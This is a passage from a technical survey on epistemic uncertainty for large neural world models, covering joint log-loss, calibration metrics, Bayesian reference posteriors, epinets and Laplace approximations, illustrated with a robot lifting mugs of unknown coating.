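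Mutual information is low for rare dangers. In the Bayesian guardrail example with three hypothetical coatings, a slick coating has a posterior weight of 0.02 and a 0.5 chance of harm, and the mutual information about harm is only 0.04 nats. A threshold tuned to catch the evenly divided case would allow that lift.

For continuous outputs such as image features, researchers usually take the variance of the members' mean predictions as the spread.

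### Joint predictions and good decisions

A prediction for one input cannot show whether a probability of 0.5 comes from ambiguity or ignorance. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that predicts whether a random person would label a drawing a rabbit or a duck. Suppose the network gives each label a probability of 0.5, and two people label the same drawing. If the drawing is ambiguous, the joint prediction, one distribution over both labels together, is:

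| Ambiguity | Second label: rabbit | Second label: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First label: rabbit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First label: duck | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If people would all agree but the network has not learned which label they use, it is:

| Ignorance | Second label: rabbit | Second label: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First label: rabbit | 0.5 | 0 |
| First label: duck | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row and column adds up to 0.5 in both tables, so the predictions for a single label are identical. Once the first person has answered "rabbit", the chance that the second person gives the same answer stays at 0.5 under ambiguity but rises to 1 under ignorance.

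A model with uncertain weights produces a joint prediction for $\tau$ inputs by multiplying the probabilities within each setting of the weights and only then averaging:

$$\hat P(y_{1:\tau} \mid x_{1:\tau}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p(y_t \mid x_t, \theta)\Big].$$

The joint log-loss is $-\ln \hat P(y_{1:\tau} \mid x_{1:\tau})$ for the labels that actually occur. If ten people all say "rabbit", the loss is 6.9 for a network that predicted ambiguity and 0.69 for one that predicted ignorance. Adding up ten separate log-losses would give 6.9 for both. If the drawing divides opinion and the answers are mixed, a network that predicted unanimity has infinite joint log-loss, because it assigned those answers zero probability.

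Osband and colleagues informally state two theorems that connect this measure to decisions. The first says that there is a decision problem in which a model has a small expected log-loss on single labels but acts no better than random guessing. The second says that a small expected joint log-loss leads to nearly optimal expected reward in any decision problem.

For safety, the excess in expected joint log-loss over the exact posterior may need to be very small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this excess is at most $\kappa$ nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the lost reward to $\sqrt{2\kappa}$. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 with this bound requires $\kappa$ to be no more than 0.00005. Also, $\kappa$ is an average over test inputs, which may differ from the inputs a planner chooses.

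Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, tested predictions of single labels and of ten labels together on small artificial problems with two-dimensional inputs. They scored each method against the true probabilities, with lower scores being better. An ordinary network scored 0.129 on single labels and 1.367 on ten together. A deep ensemble did hardly any better, with 0.128 and 1.356. Giving each ensemble member its own fixed random function, to represent prior uncertainty, lowered the joint score to 1.015. The best joint score, 0.947, came from a sampler that approximates the posterior using small batches of data, but it used orders of magnitude more compute. In a further test on sequential decisions, performance correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly with the quality of single-label predictions.

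Joint predictions are harder to evaluate on images because randomly chosen images are mostly unrelated, so knowing the label of one hardly changes the prediction for another. The ImageNet evaluation in *Epistemic Neural Networks* therefore repeats inputs within each group.

### Comparing uncertainty with actual errors

Other measures compare the stated uncertainty with what happened. For $n$ test inputs, coverage is

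$$C = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{\,l(x_i) \le y_i \le h(x_i)\,\},$$

where $l$ and $h$ are the lower and upper ends of the stated interval and $\mathbf{1}$ counts the outcomes between them. A set of 90% intervals should have $C \approx 0.9$, but the average can conceal a failure. If 95% of recorded lifts are familiar and have a coverage of 0.94, while the rest are unfamiliar and have a coverage of 0.14, the total is still 0.90.

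The error-to-spread ratio compares the size of the errors with the predicted standard deviations $\sigma_i$:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}.$$

A ratio of 5 means that the uncertainty is on average five times too small. The calibrated-model condition in safe reinforcement learning must hold even for the worst input, so an average ratio near 1 does not show that the condition is met.

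Rank correlation with error tests only the order. Researchers rank the inputs by uncertainty and again by the size of the error, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$. The result is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Multiplying every uncertainty by 100 leaves it unchanged.

All three measures depend on actual outcomes, which include aleatoric noise. For the well-studied mug, a perfect epistemic estimate is zero, yet the prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5 on every lift. If the denominator contained only the spread, $R$ would be infinite. Coverage and $R$ therefore need the total predicted uncertainty. In a simulator, researchers can average out the noise by repeating the same lift many times, which leaves only the error that the epistemic estimate should predict.

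### Comparisons with a reference posterior

Izmailov and co-authors used 512 of Google's TPU chips to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). For a dataset of small images in ten classes, this took as much compute as more than 60 million epochs, or passes through the training data. If the 10-billion-parameter world model sees its trillion tokens once in training, the same number of passes would take more than 60 million times its training compute.

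Two measures show how close the cheaper methods came to the reference. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and the reference choose the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. An ensemble of 50 networks agreed with the reference on about 92% of images, with a total variation of about 0.12, which made it about as close as a basic small-batch sampler. Separate chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo agreed on about 94%, with a total variation of about 0.07. Mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, had about 89% agreement and a total variation of about 0.14.

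These results reveal little about epistemic uncertainty, because agreement and total variation compare only the averaged predictions. A method that treated the unknown coating as random, like a well-studied coin flip, would still match the reference perfectly on both measures.

The reference predicted better than ordinarily trained networks and deep ensembles on images like those in the training set. It did surprisingly badly on corrupted images, and with added noise it could be less accurate than a single ordinary network. One possible explanation is that the training data leave some weights unconstrained. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weight never affects a prediction, so by Bayes' rule the posterior for that weight equals the prior. When noise brightens the pixel, it shifts each sampled network's prediction by an arbitrary amount. Ordinary training with a penalty on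 large weights would have shrunk that weight towards zero. A robot camera with a permanently dark corner could cause the same problem.

By 2025, Jordahn and colleagues still called this the largest experiment of its kind, and they noted that other researchers had questioned whether its chains fully explored the posterior. Newer comparisons use smaller problems or different samplers. Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, trained on 1,200 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 7 and tested on these digits as well as on unfamiliar inputs, such as 8s, 9s and noise. They report the mutual information separately for correct, incorrect and unfamiliar cases:

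| Method | Epochs | Accuracy | Correct | Incorrect | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | 176 | 92.4% | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Ensemble of 80 | 178 | 92.5% | 0.011 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, stopped early | 160 | 78.4% | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.598 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, reference | at least 20,000 | 93.6% | 0.097 | 0.410 | 0.713 |

The ten-member ensemble put the three groups in the right order but understated the reference values by factors of 6 to 10. Increasing it to 80 members barely helped, so the shortfall did not come from having too few members. The ensemble's spread might still be accurate enough for ranking inputs, but it would need a large correction to be used as a bound. These factors are group averages, so some inputs may need a larger correction.

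Researchers have also applied sampling to larger networks. Sommer and Rügamer collect results for networks of 11 million to 73 million parameters in which samplers matched or beat their baselines. In one case, the sampler covered 218 million of a language model's 8 billion parameters. They argue that, from a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the initial training. On small tabular datasets, *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) found that sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty than ten-member ensembles and two less computationally demanding approximations.

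None of this provides a reference posterior for a world model with billions of parameters. A sampler that scores better than an ensemble has not necessarily covered the posterior. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on simplified networks of up to about 100 million parameters, for which the shape of the posterior around a solution is known exactly. The samplers recovered useful information about that local shape but were not guaranteed to cover the whole posterior. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (November 2026) still named the amount of computation required as the obstacle to wide use of Bayesian methods. In practice, developers of large models can compare a method that needs less computation with a deep ensemble, or with a true reference on a much smaller network.

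### A frequentist reading of ensembles

If ensembles approximate the posterior so loosely, their success in practice needs another explanation. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) offers a frequentist one, based on how much a prediction would change if someone collected the data again and retrained the network.

They imitate new data with the bootstrap, which here gives each training example a random weight and retrains the network. Their estimator puts the bootstrapped networks into the formula for mutual information. They prove that its ratio to the Bayesian value approaches 1 as the data grow, provided that the model can represent the truth and the data determine its weights uniquely. In the same limit, for an outcome with probability $p$,

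$$I(y;\theta \mid x, D) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2\,p(1-p)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$ is the variance of the predicted probability. The same variance therefore counts about 25 times as much at $p = 0.01$ as at $p = 0.5$.

The bootstrap estimate splits exactly into a part from reweighting the data and a part from the random seeds. A deep ensemble varies only the seeds, so it can capture only the second part. Jain and Bates measured both parts on two sets of everyday images, a set of skin-lesion images and a set of news articles. The data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. The ensemble's estimate was 0.83 to 0.94 times as large as the seed part, and the rank correlation between them was 0.87 to 0.96. Together, these figures imply that the ensembles captured roughly 54% to 78% of the bootstrap total.

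In the digit experiment, by contrast, the ensemble captured only 10% to 17% of the reference value. The tasks differ, and so do the quantities measured. With 1,200 images, the data leave many weights undetermined, and the proof's assumptions do not hold. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo counts every plausible setting of the weights, including those that training rarely finds and the bootstrap therefore misses. For example, if the data contain no objects with a certain glossy coating, every training run might treat the coating as if it were rubber. New seeds would then produce no disagreement, and neither would reweighting the data, because there are no examples of the coating to reweight. A posterior could still give some probability to the coating being slick.

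### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a method that uses less compute reproduces the uncertainty of a compute-intensive one. High fidelity doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In the digit experiment, the early-stopped sampler's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs (0.598) was much closer to the reference (0.713) than the ensemble's was (0.122), yet the sampler misclassified more than a fifth of the familiar digits. The 2021 reference had poor accuracy on corrupted images, so a perfect copy would have too, and a less faithful method could have predicted better.

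Which property an operator needs depends on the safety argument. The Bayesian oracle needs fidelity to the posterior itself, not just to an ensemble. A bound on the model's error needs to hold in reality, whether or not the method resembles Bayesian inference. Error and coverage can only be measured where someone knows the outcome, but fidelity can be measured without it. For example, an operator can run an ensemble and a method that takes less compute on movements that the planner proposes for the unfamiliar mug, and compare their spreads before the arm lifts anything. To measure coverage for the same movements, the operator has to carry them out, either on the robot or in a simulator that represents the coating correctly.

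## Epinets

Most of the computation in a deep ensemble goes to multiple copies of a large network. An epinet is a small network added to a single large one, and its output varies with a random vector. The spread of predictions across many random draws estimates epistemic uncertainty. Osband and colleagues introduced the design in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, which also gives a general definition that covers both epinets and ensembles.

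### Epistemic neural networks

An ordinary network computes an output $f_\theta(x)$ from an input $x$. An epistemic neural network computes $f_\theta(x, z)$, where the epistemic index $z$ is drawn from a fixed reference distribution $P_Z$, such as a standard Gaussian. The network represents epistemic uncertainty by how much its output varies with $z$. For the well-studied slippery mug, the network should give a 0.5 chance of slipping at every $z$. For the mug with the unknown coating, it might predict that the mug holds when $z$ is positive and slips when $z$ is negative. A joint prediction uses the same $z$ for all inputs in each draw and averages over many draws.

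A deep ensemble fits this definition. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) writes an ensemble of $K$ networks as $f(x,z) = f_{\theta_z}(x)$, with $z$ drawn uniformly from the integers 1 to $K$.

Every Bayesian neural network, meaning a network with a probability distribution over its weights, is an epistemic neural network. The proof by Osband and colleagues uses a function $T$ that turns Gaussian noise $z$ into samples from the weight distribution. Setting $f(x,z) = f_{T(z)}(x)$ then reproduces all the joint predictions of the Bayesian network.

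The converse is false. Take the linear network $f_\theta(x) = \theta^\top x$ and add a term $cz$, with $c \neq 0$. At $x = 0$, the linear network outputs zero for every $\theta$, so no distribution over $\theta$ can produce the variation that $cz$ adds there. An epistemic neural network can therefore represent uncertainty over functions that its base network cannot compute. But the definition doesn't require that uncertainty to be accurate. Any function of $x$ and $z$ qualifies, and its distribution over $z$ need not follow Bayes' rule.

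### The parts of an epinet

The epinet's output is added to that of the large network, which here goes by the name of base network:

$$f_\theta(x,z) = \underbrace{\mu_\zeta(x)}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L_\eta(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],\, z)}_{\text{learnable part}} + \underbrace{\sigma^P(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],\, z)}_{\text{prior network}}.$$

The features $\phi_\zeta(x)$ usually come from the last layer of the trunk, the large part of the base network. The abbreviation sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that the optimiser treats the features as constants, so errors in the epinet's output never change the trunk. Osband and colleagues found that models trained this way more reliably performed well on new data. If the base network is already trained, developers can freeze all its weights.

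The learnable part is a small fully connected network that takes the features and $z$ and returns a matrix, which is then multiplied by $z$:

$$\sigma^L_\eta(\phi, z) = \mathrm{mlp}_\eta([\phi, z])^\top z.$$

The prior network $\sigma^P$ often has the same structure but different random weights, which never change. It supplies the variation that represents uncertainty before any data arrive.

For classification, $f_\theta(x,z)$ is a list of scores that a standard formula converts into probabilities. A world model that predicts continuous quantities needs another output for aleatoric uncertainty. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) adds a head that predicts a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which does not depend on $z$. A sampled outcome is $\mu(x) + \eta(x,z) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon$, where the epinet $\eta$ represents epistemic uncertainty and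 the Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, scaled by $\sigma(x)$, represents aleatoric uncertainty. A single Gaussian at each $z$ still poorly describes a lift in which the mug either holds or falls.

### Training and the prior network

One step of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of examples and several values of $z$.
2. Compute the base output and the features once per example, and the epinet's output for every value of $z$.
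3. Average the loss over all pairs of an example and an index. For classification, the loss is $-\ln p(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ plus a penalty on large weights.
4. Update the learnable weights and leave the prior network unchanged.

The loss compares each prediction with the same label whatever the value of $z$, so a network could minimise it by ignoring $z$. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace an ensemble of value estimates with an epinet. They point out that the distribution can collapse to a single point without a prior, early stopping or other regularisation.

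To see what the prior network contributes, suppose the model predicts how many millimetres a mug slips during a lift. The trunk supplies one feature, $\phi_1$, for the familiar coating and another, $\phi_2$, for the unfamiliar one, and $z$ is a scalar drawn from a standard Gaussian. The prior network returns $z(2\phi_1 + 3\phi_2)$, and the learnable part returns $z(w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2)$, where both weights start at zero.

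In the training data, every mug has the familiar coating, so $\phi = (1, 0)$, and slips by 5 mm. The base network already predicts 5 mm. The squared error, averaged over $z$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(5 + z(2 + w_1) - 5)^2\big] = (2 + w_1)^2.$$

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 moves $w_1$ from 0 to −1, −1.5, −1.75 and onwards to −2, where the learnable part cancels the prior network. The weight $w_2$ stays at zero because $\phi_2$ is zero in every example. The standard deviation of the prediction over $z$ changes like this:

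| Mug | Features | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar coating | (1, 0) | 2 mm | 0 mm |
| Half of each coating | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Unfamiliar coating | (0, 1) | 3 mm | 3 mm |

The 3 mm in the last row comes entirely from the prior network. If its second weight had been 0.3 instead of 3, the spread would have been 0.3 mm and the training loss would have been exactly the same. The size of the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs is therefore largely a design choice, and an operator who wants to use it as a bound on the model's error has to justify that choice by other means. Osband and colleagues found in their experiments that performance was sensitive to the scale of the prior.

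If slips vary randomly by 1 mm around their mean, 100 lifts leave an uncertainty of about 0.1 mm in the mean, but the plain loss would still push the spread towards zero. The remedy is to shift each training target by $\sigma c_i^\top z$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $c_i$ is a fixed random direction for example $i$, so that each index $z$ has a slightly different version of the data. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the exact Bayesian posterior as the number of dimensions of $z$ grows, but the proof does not extend to deep networks.

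### The cost of 100 index samples

Because the base output and the features do not depend on $z$, the large network has to run only once for each input. For the hypothetical world model with 10 billion parameters and 256 tokens per predicted image, one pass takes about $5.1 \times 10^{12}$ operations.

If the trunk supplies 4,096 features per token and the model predicts 1,024 numbers per token, an epinet with a 10-dimensional index and two hidden layers of 256 units would have about 7.5 million weights, split equally between the learnable part and a prior network. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) uses the same index and hidden-layer sizes in its epinets for an image classifier.

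| | Operations per predicted image |
|---|---|
| Base network, one pass | $5.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Epinet, 100 index samples | $0.4 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Both together | $5.5 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 100 separate networks | $5.1 \times 10^{14}$ |

The epinet adds about 7% to the computation needed for a prediction, while an ensemble of 100 models needs 100 times as much. Existing applications draw more than 100 samples from the epinet. *TerraBind* (2026), which predicts how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins, draws about 1,000 with negligible overhead.

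Rollouts remove much of this advantage. If each of 100 indices produces its own next state and the model feeds those states back in, the base network receives 100 different inputs at the second step. A five-step rollout then takes 401 passes through the base network instead of 5. The operator can avoid this by following only the average prediction and measuring the spread at each step, but then an error at one step does not affect the uncertainty at the next.

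Drawing more samples also does not guarantee that a rare hypothesis appears among them. An epinet can produce 149 samples with little compute, and if they came from an exact posterior, they would very probably include the slick coating. But an epinet's samples vary because of a random prior network whose effect the data have partly cancelled, and nothing in the training makes 2% of the indices correspond to a slick coating.

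### Results on synthetic data and ImageNet

The original experiments, published between 2021 and 2023, mainly used joint log-loss, which scores the probability assigned to several labels together. Osband and colleagues compared epinets with ensembles of up to 100 members on the Neural Testbed's artificial problems. After tuning, all the methods made similar predictions for single inputs. The epinet made better joint predictions than the 100-member ensemble, although the whole model was less than twice the size of one ensemble member.

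They then added epinets to ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, that had already been trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The ResNets' weights stayed fixed while the epinet trained. This took 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the base network. With a 30-dimensional index and 50 hidden units, the epinet's learnable part has about 1.6 million weights, while the smallest ResNet in the experiment has about 26 million.

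The epinet hardly changed the classification error or the log-loss on single images. On joint log-loss, it outperformed an ensemble of 100 ResNets by a wide margin, with fewer total parameters than two of those ResNets. Even 1,000 index samples accounted for less than half of the computation per prediction. Ten samples were enough to improve on the plain ResNet, and joint log-loss was still improving beyond 1,000.

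The size of this gain depends partly on how the test works. Each group of ten inputs consists of repeated copies of two images, and identical ImageNet images almost always have the same label. A model can therefore score well by treating most of its uncertainty about every image as epistemic, even if it cannot distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Replacing the copies with randomly cropped and flipped versions gave similar results, but these versions also share a label.

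The scores also compare predictions with actual labels, so they do not measure how closely an epinet matches the ensemble. An epinet can have a lower joint log-loss than an ensemble even if the two assign high uncertainty to different inputs.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* confirmed the link between better joint predictions and better decisions. Its agents draw one value of $z$ and choose the action that looks best under it. On artificial decision problems, epinets matched or outperformed large ensembles while using a small fraction of the compute. Agents in these tasks can correct their mistakes by trying again, but an operator who spills coffee on someone can't undo it that way.

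### Unfamiliar images

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the same ImageNet epinets, without retraining, on three sets of difficult images. The comparison included ensembles of up to 30 ResNets.

One set contains photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them. The epinet and its base network had similar accuracy on this set, below 10%. Another set contains ordinary test images with artificial corruptions such as noise, and the epinet again made about as many errors as its base network. On both sets, the epinet had a much better joint log-loss than the ensembles.

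The remaining set, ImageNet-O, is closest to the problem of the unknown coating, because its images belong to none of the classes in the training data. A useful uncertainty estimate would be higher for these images than for familiar ones. The epinet separated the two groups slightly better than the ResNet and the ensemble, but not much better than random guessing. On average, the ResNets and ensembles assigned higher confidence to the unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones.

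Lu and colleagues measured confidence by the highest class probability after averaging over $z$. This measure mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so the spread over $z$ might have separated the groups better. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have a much better joint log-loss than others and yet almost completely fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model needs a stronger prior, for example by training it on altered images.

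### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

The largest application of epinets so far is a reward model, a network that predicts which of two language model answers a person would prefer. In the Google DeepMind study *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues built one from a Gemma language model with about 9 billion parameters.

"Scalable epistemic uncertainty for large neural world models" uses an epistemic neural network with a discrete index, $Z = 0, \dots, 100$, instead of a Gaussian one. At $Z = 0$, a single head returns the model's best estimate of the reward. For each of the other 100 values, the model adds the outputs of a fixed prior network and a trainable network to that estimate. All the heads share one trunk, and together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. The trunk learns only from the best-estimate head and stays frozen while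 the other heads train.

For each prompt, the language model generates 16 answers. The algorithm selects the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the 100 heads and gets feedback on which answer is better. In one example, the task was to classify the sentiment of a comment. The lowest-variance pair was two ways of writing "positive", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "neutral", so feedback on the latter would be more informative.

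With fewer than 20,000 such comparisons, the language model performed as well as one trained by a conventional method on 200,000. The thousandfold saving at one million comparisons is extrapolated from fitted curves. The tenfold saving comes from the whole algorithm, not from the uncertainty estimates alone. The algorithm also updates both models continually and includes a change that prevents training from collapsing. A version with these features but without the uncertainty estimates did much better than the conventional method, though not as well as the full algorithm.

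A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, simulated all the preferences. The study shows that many small heads on a 9-billion-parameter trunk can usefully rank questions by how informative the answers would be. It does not test whether the spread of the heads' predictions matches the size of the smaller reward model's errors, or compare the heads with an ensemble of separate 9-billion-parameter networks.

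### Priors and gaps in the data

If the spread on unfamiliar inputs comes from the prior network, the prior's shape matters as well as its scale. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ETH Zürich, tested this on a curve with one input. The training data formed three narrow clusters of 50 points with wide gaps between them. An ensemble of 10 networks lost its uncertainty in the gaps, even though its predictions there were inaccurate. An epistemic neural network with a standard random network as its prior also lost its uncertainty there.

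Random networks of this type were almost linear over the range of the data. Suppose the prior is $z(a + bx)$ and the data lie at $x = 1$ and $x = 3$. A learnable line that cancels the prior at both points also cancels it at $x = 2$ and everywhere else.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the standard prior with a sum of $m$ random waves,

$$g(x, z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\, \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(\omega_{z,i}^\top x + b_{z,i}),$$

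where each index has its own random frequencies $\omega$ and shifts $b$. The designer sets a length scale $\ell$, and the prior's values at two inputs a distance $d$ apart then have a correlation of about $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$. With $\ell = 0.25$, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 0.25 and 0.14 at a distance of 0.5. Cancelling such a prior at the data points leaves most of its variation in the gaps, and the uncertainty grew with distance from the data, as intended.

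They also tested the methods on eight standard regression datasets, removing the middle third of one input's range from the training data. The first column shows how well the uncertainty separated familiar points from removed points with large errors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second shows the correlation between the uncertainty and the size of the error.

| Method | Separation | Correlation with error |
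|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Standard random prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Wave prior, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Wave prior, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The wave prior was best at detecting gaps, but the ensemble's uncertainty correlated more strongly with the size of the errors. A monitor that hands control to a person in unfamiliar situations might do better with the wave prior. A planner that compares risky movements needs uncertainty that correlates with the size of the errors, and this correlation was weak for every method.

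The formula also assumes that inputs closer together are more similar. That is reasonable for joint angles and velocities, but a change in lighting can alter almost every pixel in a photograph of the same mug. Diaz-Bone and colleagues leave images to future work. In their exploration experiments, they chose $\ell$ for each environment by trying four values. An operator cannot tune $\ell$ this way for coatings that nobody has tested.

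### Inputs that the trunk has merged

An epinet that takes only the trunk's features as input cannot distinguish two inputs with the same features. If $\phi(x) = \phi(x')$, then

$$\sigma(\phi(x), z) = \sigma(\phi(x'), z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

In the numerical example, the unfamiliar coating had its own feature, and its spread remained at 3 mm. If the trunk maps the unfamiliar mug to $(1, 0)$, the same features as the familiar one, the spread after training is zero. If it maps the mug to $(0.95, 0.05)$, the spread is 0.15 mm. Once the features no longer distinguish the two mugs, more index samples, a larger epinet or a wave prior over the features would not recover the difference.

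Researchers call this feature collapse, and ordinary training encourages it. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) notes that ignoring details irrelevant to the task is a strength of trained classifiers, but makes it harder to measure uncertainty from their features. If gloss never affected a lift in the training data, nothing in training pushes the trunk to represent it. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that when features collapse, a Gaussian process on top of them can assign high confidence to unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two small networks had the same test accuracy, although only one had merged the features of different inputs.

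Developers can give the prior network direct access to the image. The ImageNet epinet does this with 30 small random networks that take the pixels as input. Suppose the prior also contains a term $3zp$, where $p$ is 1 if the image contains a shiny patch and 0 otherwise. If the unfamiliar mug has such a patch and no familiar mug does, the predictions for the unfamiliar mug regain a spread of 3 mm, even when the trunk gives both mugs the same features.

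But if a bright lamp also puts shiny patches on half of the familiar mugs, the learnable part can cancel only the average of the prior, because it receives only the merged features. The spread then becomes 1.5 mm for every mug, familiar or not. So access to the pixels helps only if the unfamiliar input differs from familiar ones in a way that they don't differ from each other. The epinets that did little better than guessing on ImageNet-O already had this access.

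Another remedy is to constrain the trunk during training so that different inputs keep different features. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), this constraint separated the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which otherwise overlapped. Adding the constraint requires retraining the large network, which removes one of the epinet's main advantages. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs also may not give good epistemic uncertainty closer to the training data, according to *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations*.

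A full ensemble is partly protected because its members have separate trunks, which may discard different details. This protection is limited in a feature-space world model such as RoboJEPA, because if the fixed image encoder maps two coatings to the same features, every member gets the same input for both. Only members with separately trained encoders could differ in whether they distinguish the coatings.

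### Epinets and world models

No one appears to have published a test of an epinet on a world model of any size. Recent work on world models uses other methods. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), for example, compares dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, with five heads on a shared recurrent trunk. Zidan and colleagues discuss ensembles and Bayesian models as ways to represent epistemic uncertainty in world models.

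The closest application is probably *E-PINNs* (2025), which adds epinets to networks that learn the solutions of physical equations. Those networks are given the equations, whereas a world model has to learn the dynamics from data. The Gemma reward model is large enough, but each of its heads returns a single number for a finished answer. A world model's epinet would have to represent how errors in hundreds of image patches vary together, for movements that a planner chose partly because their predicted uncertainty was low.

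## Laplace approximations over the last layer or a subnetwork

An epinet needs its own training, and its spread on unfamiliar inputs comes mostly from a random network chosen by the designer. The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and derives the uncertainty from the shape of the loss around its weights. The data determine a weight well if changing it slightly makes the fit much worse, and poorly if the fit hardly changes, because many other values would then have been just as plausible. The method dates from the 18th century, and David MacKay developed it for neural networks in 1992.

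### A Gaussian around the trained weights

Training with a penalty on large weights searches for a minimum of $U(\theta) = -\log p(D \mid \theta) - \log p(\theta)$, the same function that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats as a landscape. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, derive the approximation from the trained weights $\hat\theta$ at the bottom of a valley. The slope there is zero, so a second-order expansion leaves only a constant and a quadratic term:

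$$U(\theta) \approx U(\hat\theta) + \tfrac12 (\theta - \hat\theta)^\top A\, (\theta - \hat\theta), \qquad A = \nabla^2 U(\hat\theta).$$

The matrix $A$ is the Hessian, which contains all second derivatives. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-U(\theta)}$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\, A^{-1}).$$

For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.

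In a real network the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Researchers therefore usually replace the part that comes from the data with the Gauss–Newton matrix:

$$A \approx \gamma I + \sum_n J(x_n)^\top \Lambda_n J(x_n).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the prior precision, the inverse of each weight's prior variance. The Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight, and $\Lambda_n$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the usual losses, the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Using it in place of the Hessian amounts to treating the network as linear in its weights near $\hat\theta$.

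Linearised prediction makes the same assumption:

$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\hat\theta) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta).$$

The output then has a Gaussian distribution with mean $f(x,\hat\theta)$ and epistemic variance $J(x)A^{-1}J(x)^\top$. The mean is the network's original prediction, so accuracy stays the same. Drawing weights from the Gaussian posterior and running the original, non-linear network can give poor predictions, because the posterior uses the curvature of the linearised network.

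For a yes-or-no outcome, a common shortcut divides the network's score by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance of the score. Suppose the world model gives a coffee spill a score of −6.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.001. With $v = 25$, the probability rises to 0.11. It approaches 0.5 as $v$ grows but never passes it, so the shortcut can make a wrong "no spill" prediction less confident but cannot reverse it.

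### What fits in memory

For $D$ weights, the matrix $A$ has $D^2$ entries. Take a network with about a billion weights, in 60 layers that each have 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs:

| Form | Entries | Memory at 4 bytes each | Correlations between weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | $10^{18}$ | 4 exabytes | All |
| One full block per layer | $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ | 68 petabytes | Within each layer |
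| Kronecker-factored | $2 \times 10^9$ | 8 gigabytes | Within each layer, approximately |
| Diagonal | $10^9$ | 4 gigabytes | None |

Inverting the full matrix would take on the order of $D^3 = 10^{27}$ operations, or about 80 years on the 1,000 accelerators from the ensemble example.

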